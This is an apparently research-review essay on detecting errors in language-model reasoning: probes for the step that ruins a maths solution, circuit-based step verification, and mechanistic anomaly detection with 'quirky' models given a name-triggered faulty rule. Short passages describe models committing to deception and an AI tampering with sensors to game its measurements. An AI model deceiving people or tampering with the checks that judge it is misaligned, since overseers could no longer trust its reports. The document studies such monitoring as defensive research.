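The success rate first reaches its lowest value at step 1. But the model found the right answer in three of eight continuations from step 3, so step 1 can't have ruined the solution. Either all eight continuations from step 1 failed by chance, or step 1 contained a mistake that step 2 corrected. The PIT step is step 4, because the model doesn't recover at any later step.

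The 0.1 threshold means that one success in sixteen rollouts does not count as a real chance of recovery, while one in eight does.

The name "PIT step" resembles "first pit", which *Self-Explore* (Hwang, 2024) uses for the first wrong step in a solution. That paper trains models to improve by finding this step. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, by Setlur, Garg and colleagues, uses the term for a step after which the model's continuations are expected to fail. According to Subhnil and colleagues, Setlur's team in practice chose the first step with the lowest estimated success rate. On the data of Subhnil and colleagues, that rule picked the PIT step in only 15% of ruined traces for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

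A definition based on rollouts also covers failures without an obvious false statement, such as a bad choice of method. Such failures may be common. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model that solved 27.8% of its problems and found a locatable false equation in 32.9% of its failures. In about half of those, the false equation was the first step. So at most 16% of the failures began with correct steps that a repair could have kept.

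### Wrong answers that pass the probe

The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues, which they call the confidence probe, is a small transformer with about 16 million parameters. It reads one vector per step and estimates after each step how likely the final answer is to be right. They trained it on right and wrong final answers, without rollouts.

The probe's lead over the eleven-feature text baseline was small, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. This fell short of the 0.05 lead that the team required. The baseline used decision trees. A logistic regression on the same features would have scored only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would then have met the requirement.

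Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contained information that the features lacked. The combination was barely better than the probe alone, which suggests that the probe already captures most of the useful information in the features.

The probe caught some kinds of failure better than others. In the table below, a wrong trace counts as missed if, at the last step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

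| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined trace | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because at least four in five traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence to put the chance of a correct answer below 50%.

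The differences might arise because the model becomes confident in the wrong approach after a ruinous step but remains uncertain in a near miss. Simple differences between the traces don't fully account for the pattern at 8B, where the probe still missed ruined traces more often than near misses by 12.5 percentage points after adjustments for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate at step 0. At 4B the adjusted difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the team had set in advance as the smallest effect that would count.

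A second probe on the same hidden states gave the opposite order. For wrong traces, the team trained this probe on rollout success rates instead of the final result. At 8B, the confidence probe scored a random ruined trace above a random near miss 76% of the time, but the second probe did so 40% of the time. At 4B, the figures were 67% and 36%. Yet the two probes predicted whether an answer was right about equally well, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other.

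The difference in order probably comes from the training targets. A near miss is defined as a trace whose success rate is still above 10% at the last point tested, while a ruined trace has fallen to 10% or below. A probe trained on those rates therefore learns to score near misses higher. The confidence probe learns how often traces with similar hidden states end in a right answer, and a trace that confidently derives the wrong result may well resemble a successful one. The hidden states contain enough information to produce either order, depending on how the probe is trained.

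The reversal shows that the confidence probe alone cannot establish that the model trusts its ruined solutions more than its near misses. The same caution applies to the claim that a probe for wrong answers reveals a model's hidden awareness of its errors. Subhnil and colleagues' two probes also differed in how they read the sequence, how they weighted steps and how long they were trained, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

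### Searching for the ruinous step

PIT steps tend to come late. The median position is 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. This makes a simple guess surprisingly effective. For a trace of L steps, the length rule predicts step

t = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a fraction fitted on other ruined traces. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 9 in a trace of 13 steps. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the PIT step, so here any PIT step from 7 to 11 would count.

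For the 4B model, the team trained a "pointer probe" specifically to find the PIT step, using 8,971 labelled ruined traces. Unlike a live monitor, this probe uses the complete trace, including everything after the PIT step. For the 8B model, the team tested only a probe trained to estimate success rates, and computed the PIT step from its estimates.

| Test | Ruined traces | Probe, within two steps | Length rule, within two steps | Runs in which the probe did better |
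|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, pointer probe, second set of labels | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, probe for success rates | about 2,850 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The pointer probe's figure in the first row is the average of five runs. The other five runs weighted the training examples differently and averaged 45.2%. The confidence interval for the difference in the first row runs from −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points, so the probe is not clearly worse than the length rule. But it has no measurable advantage either, even though it reads thousands of numbers per step and the length rule only counts the steps.

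However, the pointer probe does more than imitate the length rule. In every run, exactly one of the two methods found the PIT step in about a third of the traces, and each method accounted for about half of those successes. The average of five pointer probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other weighting, the lead was 1.7 points, which could be chance. There may be a weak signal that random differences between training runs hide in any single probe.

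Simpler signals at the PIT step mostly reflected its position in the trace. For the 8B model, the confidence probe's estimate was 3.5 percentage points lower there than at other steps in the same trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in similar positions. On thousands of ruined traces from each model, a step's distance from the steps of correct solutions identified the PIT step with an AUROC of about 0.55, while position alone scored 0.69 for the 4B model and 0.74 for the 8B model. This result doesn't directly test detectors that look for sudden movement between steps, but they would also have to outperform position.

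Rollouts can locate the step much more accurately. The team simulated a search that checks every second step and then narrows down the interval in which the best remaining rate falls to 0.1 or less. It came within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4% of 818 ruined traces, using rollouts from an average of 6.6 points per trace. Because the search used the same stored rollouts that define the PIT step, this result shows that most points can be skipped but doesn't establish how accurate a search with new rollouts would be. The search also takes more computation than a probe, which needs no continuations. With four to eight rollouts per point, the search needs at least 26 continuations per trace.

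A solution can go wrong at a single token. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) used 64 rollouts per position to find tokens at which the chance of success drops sharply. Removing such a token and letting the model continue could restore its performance. Subhnil and colleagues read only one position in each step of 400 tokens or more, so they might easily miss the effect of one bad token.

### What a monitor cannot know in advance

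Locating the PIT step while the model is still writing may be impossible in some cases, even with perfect access to its hidden states, because whether a step meets the definition depends on what happens later.

Suppose a model makes a mistake at step 4, and the success rate in the rollouts drops to zero. In one continuation, the model never corrects the mistake, so the PIT step is step 4. In another, it corrects the mistake at step 6 and the success rate climbs back to 50%, but a different mistake at step 8 ruins the solution for good, so the PIT step is step 8. Both traces have the same text and hidden states through step 4, so no monitor can give the right answer for both at that point.

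Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a function of the steps so far can recover the best remaining rate exactly only if those steps already determine its value. If different continuations lead to different values, no training method can remove the remaining uncertainty. A monitor can still estimate the probability that the solution is beyond recovery, which may be enough for many purposes.

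The proof does not explain why the probes failed in the experiment, because the pointer probe read finished traces, where everything that determines the PIT step had already happened. The team also did not measure how much the best remaining rate varies between continuations, so nobody knows how severe the problem is in practice.

### Noisy labels and misplaced readings

The labels are a more likely cause of the failure. If the true success rate at some point is 15%, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 27% of the time. The point then looks hopeless, and if it was the last one with a real chance of success, the rule places the PIT step too early. Estimates from sixteen rollouts agreed with deeper sampling at the same points 75% of the time, and estimates from eight agreed 64% of the time. The team also labelled 815 ruined traces twice, using two separate collections of rollouts,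 and 84 got a different kind of failure the second time.

So nobody knows how high a perfect detector could score on these labels. The team considers this the main limitation and thinks the modest success of the averaged pointer probes suggests that the hidden states contain more information than the labels can show. That is plausible, but only one of the two averages clearly beat the length rule. Testing the same probes on labels from 64 rollouts per point would be a much better way to find out.

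The misplaced reading positions add to the uncertainty. They were up to 512 tokens before the intended ones, which can be more than a whole step, although the tolerance of two steps probably reduces the effect.

The limit on rollout length also affects what the three kinds of failure mean. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout had to finish within 4,096. With a higher limit, the model might solve some problems that count as beyond it, and might recover from some ruined traces by starting again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from a partial trace with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens, and found that most apparent turning points within traces were effects of the token budget.

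Subhnil and colleagues report results for only one model family and one subject, mathematics. A different probe that reads other layers or more positions might still locate the PIT step.

### Tasks with clearer labels

Hidden states have looked more useful for finding a different kind of turning point, where a model commits to deceiving someone. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception gives an advantage, such as a card game with bluffing or the sale of a used car with hidden defects, without telling them to deceive. A program could check each outcome against the facts of the situation, so the labels did not depend on human judgement.

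The method is close to that of Subhnil and colleagues but samples more continuations, 50 at each point tested. A sentence counts as a commitment to deception if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive traces contained such a sentence, and its average position was 57% to 67% of the way through the trace.

Merrill and Srivastava trained detectors on four situations and tested them on the fifth. Detectors using hidden states recognised the commitment with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.71, and those using attention patterns did about as well. Detectors using word counts never exceeded 0.54, which suggests that the vocabulary of deception did not transfer to new situations as the internal signals did.

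The text contained much more information than the word counts captured, though. When people read excerpts that stopped just before the decisive sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26% of them, compared with 79% when the excerpts included that sentence. A language model reading the trace would therefore have been a much stronger text baseline. The main comparison also lacks a baseline that uses position alone, and the length rule shows how well such a baseline can do when the turning points come late.

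Logic puzzles also allow exact labels. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the written reasoning of Qwen3 8B, but not its hidden states, on puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. A language model translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a fact or rejecting a hypothesis. A program then builds a tree of the intermediate results and checks whether each branch can still lead to a correct solution.

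Expert reviewers agreed with 78% of ARBOR's flags for unsupported deductions but only 9% of the flags from a process reward model, a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. This suggests that judging a step requires keeping track of the steps before it. But ARBOR's program uses the rules and solutions of each task, so ARBOR can help study failures but can't monitor a model on problems whose answers are unknown.

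ARBOR also shows that an apparently bad move does not always ruin a solution. Abandoning a branch that could still have succeeded hardly changed the odds of a wrong answer, because the model usually reached the right answer another way. Deriving a result that the established facts did not permit nearly tripled those odds. Li and colleagues found that trace length and task type alone separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86, although ARBOR's counts of specific failures improved on this.

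### Deciding whether to try again

The confidence probe missed capability gaps and ruined traces about equally often, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to retry a failed problem. Subhnil and colleagues had more success with a separate classifier that uses transcoder features. It sums each feature's activation over one wrong trace, identifies unusually high totals, and predicts whether the problem was beyond the model or a single step ruined the attempt.

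| Model | Transcoder classifier, AUROC | Raw hidden states, AUROC | Best baseline without hidden states, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 |

The classifier beat the strongest of twelve baselines by an average of 0.055 on the 8B model, just above the required 0.05, and by 0.049 on the 4B model, just below it. The baselines used information such as the question, the text and length of the traces, and the model's token probabilities. The gain was small but fairly consistent, and much the same for both models.

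Raw hidden states from the same layers did worse than the best baseline. The transcoder computes its features from hidden states, so it can't add information about the trace, but it can make existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. For the 8B model, it also gives the classifier 983,040 inputs, compared with 24,576 from the hidden states. The team suspects that the larger number of inputs explains part of the gain but did not test a random expansion of the same size. The classifier works only on a finished trace already known to be wrong.

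Making the same decision from token probabilities may take less computation. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) examined 1,423 problems on which small reasoning models had failed at least once. Trying again was enough for 43% of them. For another 37%, changing the model's token probabilities during the attempt helped more, while nothing the team tried solved the remaining 20%. The team sorted the problems into groups using three measurements of the token probabilities in failed attempts. Trying again solved 65% of the problems in one group but only 40% in another.

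These measurements did not reliably predict which remedy would work best for an individual problem. But even without hidden states, they give some information about whether a failure is fixable. Subhnil and colleagues' baselines included simpler statistics of token probabilities but not these three measurements, so it is unclear whether the transcoder classifier would keep its small lead over them.

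## Checking a step by tracing how the model computed it

The transcoder classifier of Subhnil and colleagues adds up how active each feature was during a trace, but ignores how the features influenced one another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2026; first posted October 2025) describes a detector built from those influences, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV reconstructs part of the computation behind a reasoning step, summarises it in numbers, and uses them to predict whether the step is wrong. It beat every alternative the team tried on tasks it was trained for, but did much worse on new tasks and raised a great many false alarms.

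### Replacing part of each layer

The team worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The small network in each of its 32 layers is hard to interpret because each number inside it usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder learns to imitate the network in a more readable form. It turns the input x, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into 131,072 feature activations, and sets all but the 128 largest to zero:

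f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

It then adds up one fixed vector for each active feature, weighted by how active the feature is:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes ŷ as close as possible to the network's real output y. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and people can often name what it responds to, such as multiplication. The Meta team trained one transcoder per layer on 10 billion tokens of text, producing about 4.2 million features across the whole model.

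### A graph of influences

CRV next builds an attribution graph for the step. The nodes are the tokens of the text so far, the active features and the likeliest next tokens, and the arrows show which nodes influenced which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the weight of an arrow from a feature s to a later feature t as

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w measures how strongly the output of s pushes t up or down. The weights of all arrows into t add up to its total input. Suppose a multiplication feature receives 2.0 from a feature for the "×" sign, 0.5 from a feature for the number before it, and −1.0 from a feature for an open bracket. Its total input is 1.5, and the "×" sign contributed most to it.

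This simple addition works only because the method holds some things fixed, above all the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. The part of the network's output that the transcoder does not reproduce, y − ŷ, enters the graph as an "error node" with no arrows leading into it.

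CRV computes the graph at the last token of the step, then keeps only the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

### From the graph to a prediction

Graphs of different steps have different sizes and features, so CRV describes each graph with the same set of numbers. Some describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others describe the features' activations, their influence and their distribution across layers. The rest describe the connections, such as the share of possible arrows that are present and the shortest path from the input to the output. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

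Zhao and colleagues call these numbers a structural fingerprint, although the ones describing connections matter least. On arithmetic, leaving those out lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the numbers about activation and influence lowered it to 0.883.

Some of the numbers may also reflect the length of the text. The team lists the total number of active features among the most predictive numbers, but with a limit of 128 per token and layer, this total tends to grow with the amount of text the graph covers. The paper has no baseline that uses only length or position.

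### Steps with labels

CRV needs the internal states of the model that wrote the step, so the team could not use existing sets of labelled solutions. Instead, the team had Llama solve Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and the GSM8K test problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, the team also asked Llama to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. The team kept only steps on which both checks agreed and dropped everything after the first wrong step in a trace.

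This procedure seems to have removed most of the errors. Llama gave a wrong final answer for about 3,900 of the 30,000 Boolean expressions with five or more operators, but the dataset contains only about 250 wrong Boolean steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure was more likely to remove ambiguous errors. The results on synthetic data therefore apply mainly to clear errors, and wrong steps are rarer in this data than they would be in practice.

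### Results on familiar tasks

| Task | Wrong steps | CRV, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | Probes on averaged hidden states, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.54 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The best baseline for arithmetic and GSM8K was "energy", a fixed formula that combines the model's scores for all possible next tokens. For Boolean expressions, it was the probability of the most likely next token. CRV's lead on arithmetic is large and was measured on a test set with several hundred wrong steps. The Boolean test set has only about 50 wrong steps, so an AUROC measured on it could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction.

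None of the baselines checks the step's text for errors. For the synthetic tasks, a short program can check a calculation exactly, and for GSM8K, a language model produced the labels by reading the text. So the experiment can't show that the graphs contain any information about correctness that a good reader would miss.

Part of the signal is present before the model writes the step. When the team computed the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was 0.86 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Boolean expressions and 0.70 on GSM8K. The step had not yet been written, so the classifier must have responded to how hard it was or to an early sign of what the model was about to do. On GSM8K, computing the graph after the step was finished did not improve the AUROC, so CRV may be measuring the risk of an error there more than the error itself.

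### Why the probes did so badly

Ordinary probes barely beat guessing in this experiment, while the whole-trace probe of Yuan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one model. The tasks differ in ways that favour the whole-trace probe. Between 24% and 67% of its traces were wrong, so even 100 examples included many right and many wrong traces. A whole-trace probe can also do well by recognising hard problems or unfinished answers. These cues help less with single steps, because a failed trace in the Meta data supplies one wrong step and often several right ones from the same problem.

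The probes' Boolean result may be due to too few errors, since they had 4,096 inputs and only about 200 wrong steps to learn from. A shortage of errors doesn't explain the arithmetic result, where there were roughly 1,500 wrong steps. The simplicity of the classifier doesn't explain the results either, because a logistic regression on CRV's graph numbers scored 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.74 on GSM8K, where it beat gradient boosting.

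The choice of layer suggests that the probes did a poor job of extracting information from the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues tried every layer on a small validation set, and layer 0, which holds the tokens' starting vectors, worked best for Boolean expressions and GSM8K. An average of starting vectors reflects which tokens a step contains, but not their order or anything the model has computed from them, so these two probes were effectively classifying steps by word counts. On arithmetic, the energy formula scored 0.76 without any training. It depends only on the model's final hidden state, so the hidden states contained a signal that the trained probes had missed.

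The team also tried the last token alone instead of an average, and it did slightly worse, so averaging may not be the problem. A better position might be just before the model writes the result of a calculation. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, read the hidden state of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit additions. The model's answer was wrong in about half of their examples. Their detectors predicted whether the first digit of the answer would be right with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy was 80% to 90% on the steps of addition-only word problems.

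Most of those detectors also had a design suited to the task. A sum is right when the digit the model will write matches the correct digit. If each digit can be 1 or 2, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) are right, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are wrong, and no weighted sum of the two digits separates the two groups. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan therefore trained one probe for the digit the model was about to write and another for the correct digit, and flagged an error when the two disagreed. A single small neural network trained directly on right and wrong answers also worked, so the two-probe design isn't essential. Zhao and colleagues also tried a small network, without success, so the reading position and the balance of the data are more likely explanations for the difference in results.

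The gap between 0.92 and 0.54 is therefore weak evidence of how much a graph adds to hidden states in general. Nobody has yet compared CRV with a well-placed probe on the same steps.

### Thousands of false alarms

Wrong Boolean steps are so rare that an AUROC of 0.76 is of little practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV has to flag 79% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, 20 would be wrong, and CRV would catch 19 of them but also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

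| Task | Wrong steps in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | about 3,660 | 3.0% |
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | about 7,900 | 0.24% |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | about 7,440 | 7.8% |

Flagging Boolean steps at random would be right 0.2% of the time, so an alarm at this cutoff is hardly more informative than a random choice. The figure for GSM8K is higher because its error rate is higher, not because the detector works better there.

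CRV does better with a stricter cutoff than with one loose enough to catch 95% of errors. On arithmetic, its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are right across all cutoffs, was 0.29, compared with 0.012 for guessing. A random forest, another combination of decision trees, reached 0.44 using the same graph numbers. Someone with time to check only the most suspicious arithmetic steps could find a useful number of errors this way. On Boolean expressions, CRV's area was 0.01.

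### New tasks and new programming languages

Zhao and colleagues also tested each classifier on the tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives the AUROC, with the test task in the first column.

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | – | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
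| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.44 | – | 0.71 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on grade-school word problems, although these involve a lot of arithmetic. The energy formula, which needs no training, did better at 0.63. Two of the six transfers did worse than guessing, and only the transfer from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best baseline.

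Training on all three tasks recovered nearly all of the performance lost in transfer on arithmetic and GSM8K, but only about a quarter of that lost on Boolean expressions, measured from the better of the two transfers. One classifier can evidently learn several patterns of error. This isn't evidence that it would work on a fourth task, because its training data included every task it was tested on.

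The team concludes that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. That may be true, but the classifier could also fail because decision trees learn fixed cutoffs, such as a certain number of active features. If word problems produce larger graphs than short expressions, a cutoff learned on one will be wrong for the other even if the errors are similar.

Results for computer code support the same conclusion. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to single lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while the best baselines scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62. For Python, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.55 or less, even though the programming tasks and the model stayed the same and only the language changed. He and colleagues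 call this robust generalisation because it beats the probability of the most likely token, but such a drop is hard to describe as robust.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan had far more success transferring a detector. Their probes, trained on bare sums, were about 85% accurate on steps of addition-only word problems, nearly as good as probes trained on those steps. Both settings used the same operation, equation format and reading position. GSM8K as a whole also contains errors of interpretation, such as using the wrong number from the story, and arithmetic expressions contain no examples of these.

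Graphs of right and wrong answers may still differ in similar ways within one kind of task. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers per dataset from models that had been given documents to consult. On every dataset, right answers had deeper and more densely connected graphs on average, but many individual graphs could still overlap between the two groups.

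### Wrong steps among the right ones

Zhao and colleagues compressed the graph numbers for each step to two dimensions and plotted them. The wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones, rather than a separate cluster. Some areas contained only correct steps, which the team calls a "zone of computational integrity".

This is a problem for any method that treats outliers as errors. Suppose correct and wrong steps both follow bell curves with a mean of zero on some measure, but the standard deviation is 2 for correct steps and 1 for wrong ones. A wrong step would then lie farther from the mean than a correct one only 30% of the time, so a detector that used distance from the mean would have an AUROC of 0.30, worse than guessing. With a cutoff that flags the farthest 5% of correct steps, it would catch fewer than one in 10,000 wrong ones.

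Unlike an outlier detector, a classifier trained on labelled errors can learn from the same data that the most typical steps, those near the middle, are the most likely to be wrong. It then gives those steps a higher error score, which in this example would raise the AUROC to 0.70.

The plot is weaker evidence than this example, because its two dimensions may hide directions in which the wrong steps stand out. The GSM8K data also contain about 14 correct steps for every wrong one, so most points at the edges of the plot would be correct steps even if both groups had the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues did not test an outlier detector on the graph numbers, which would settle whether wrong steps stand out in these tasks.

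He and colleagues found a similar overlap in code, but describe it the other way round, with correct lines forming a dense group inside the wider spread of wrong ones. An outlier detector would have some chance of catching errors there. The two papers present their findings as consistent, and both agree that many errors look like correct work. Whether errors tend to be more or less typical than correct steps seems to depend on the task, and someone without labelled errors could not know which to expect.

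### Repairing a sum by suppressing one feature

Unlike a probe, a graph lists named features that contributed to a particular step. Zhao and colleagues used this to correct an error Llama made in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, when the brackets required it to add 7 first. It ended with 105.

CRV flagged the second step, and the classifier's most important numbers indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The team traced this to one feature in the last layer strongly associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and held that feature at zero. Llama then computed 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

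In a second case, Llama had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It calculated 41, then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. When the team strengthened a multiplication feature, Llama instead multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

The first case shows that this feature's activity affected Llama's choice at that point, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning went wrong in that feature. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. Only an addition and a multiplication remained in the expression, so discouraging "multiply" left addition as almost the only option. Forbidding the word "multiply" might have worked just as well. The error could have started much earlier, perhaps in how the model attended to the brackets. The graph doesn't explain that attention pattern because it takes it as given.

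The two cases also needed opposite changes, less multiplication in one and more in the other, and a person had to work out which change each needed. The paper doesn't report how many other repairs the team tried, or any test of suppressing other features of similar strength. Testing whether the method repairs errors reliably would require applying a fixed procedure to several hundred flagged steps and counting how many it fixes and how many correct steps it breaks.

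He et al. report a similar repair in a binary search, a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model had set the new upper limit to the middle position instead of one below it, an error that can make the program run forever. Suppressing one feature in the middle layers corrected the line. They interpret the feature as a tendency toward "greedy matching". This too is a single example, but a feature in the middle layers is at least less closely tied to the next word than one in the last layer.

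These repairs are more encouraging than the failed attempts by Yuan and colleagues to correct errors with their probe's direction, but the comparison is uneven. Yuan and colleagues applied one direction to every problem and counted the results, whereas Zhao and He each chose a feature to suit a known error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tried a simpler remedy and also counted the results. When their detector flagged a step, they told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. This corrected about 21 of 178 wrong steps and spoiled none of the 22 correct ones that the detector had flagged.

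### Cost and the substitute model

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor. They trained the transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 processors and then needed a separate graph for each of about 290,000 steps. They estimate that the method takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary probes or confidence scores. *HSRM* (2026), by contrast, presents a detector that needs no further passes through the model, because it reads the hidden states at the end of each step, which the model has already computed while writing.

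The transcoders also don't reproduce the original model perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small networks of an 18-layer model with a more powerful type of transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to several layers. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases they tested. These cases excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so the match on ordinary text would be better. The simpler type that Meta used, with a separate transcoder for each layer, did worse in their comparison.

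Error nodes can close this gap for a given text by adding back whatever the transcoders missed. The output is then identical, but the features may still compute it differently from the original network. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues also found that graphs often contained so many error nodes that researchers could not trace the important connections.

The review also gives an example from arithmetic. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that resemble entries in an addition table, one for each combination of inputs. Such a graph might still help predict errors, since prediction needs only a reliable correlation, but it would be a poor guide to why the model got a sum wrong.

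For the same reason, it matters which model is repaired. Zhao and colleagues write that they did all analysis after the first stage on the modified model. Their two corrected sums may therefore show how the modified model responds to a change in one feature, and they do not report whether the unmodified Llama responds the same way.

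## Flagging unusual internal states without examples of them

Unlike CRV, which learns from labelled errors, mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a reference set of cases in which people trust that the model worked normally. It flags outputs that the model produced in a different way, even if they look fine. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on models that answer without a chain of thought. It works almost perfectly on some tasks but is no better than guessing on others.

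### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every case in the reference set, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Later, the model may predict the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The output can't reveal the theft, but the model's internal processing should differ because it had to take the theft into account to predict the picture.

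The same problem could arise wherever people judge an AI system by measurements. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that a system choosing actions by their predicted measurements may tamper with the sensors if that is easier than achieving the goal.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while Christiano's version looks for unusual processing inside the model. A model may process an unusual input normally, and unusual processing can also occur on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model could write the same text because it doesn't encode the right answer, or because it does but has inferred that the character doesn't know it.

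Researchers have not agreed on a definition of when two outputs come from different mechanisms. ARC hoped to explain the model's behaviour on the reference set and then check whether the explanation also covers a new case, but acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of "explanation". Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, calls finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters work around the missing definition by training models with two known ways of answering and testing whether a detector can tell the two apart. This makes success easy to measure, but Jenner concedes that such tests may all be poor stand-ins for realistic cases.

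### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, another non-profit research group, built the best-known models of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a fixed, unreliable rule if it contains the name Bob.

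| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if its first digit is one higher than it should be |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any word from a list of positive words |

Bob is right about Tokyo, which lies north of the equator and east of Greenwich, but wrong about New York. When Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the answer doesn't show which rule the model used.

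The 2023 detector used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as its reference set. The team trained a probe at every layer to predict the correct answer to these questions, and recorded its output as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are positive for "yes" and negative for "no". A model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per question. The detector's score is the Mahalanobis distance between a question's numbers and those of the reference set.

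The Mahalanobis distance can catch combinations that are unusual even when each number is ordinary. Suppose the log-odds at two layers both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in the reference set, with a correlation of 0.9 because the two probes nearly always agree. The point (2, 2) has a distance of about 1, and (2, −2) has a distance of about 4.5. This may be how the detector flagged Bob's contexts, since Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer there, while those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers.

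The team tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's contexts from Alice's on the hardest quarter of the questions, so the normal test cases also differed somewhat from the reference set. The average AUROC over 11 sets of questions was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. One of the two best kinds scored at least 0.99 on eight sets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models' behaviour in the two contexts differed less.

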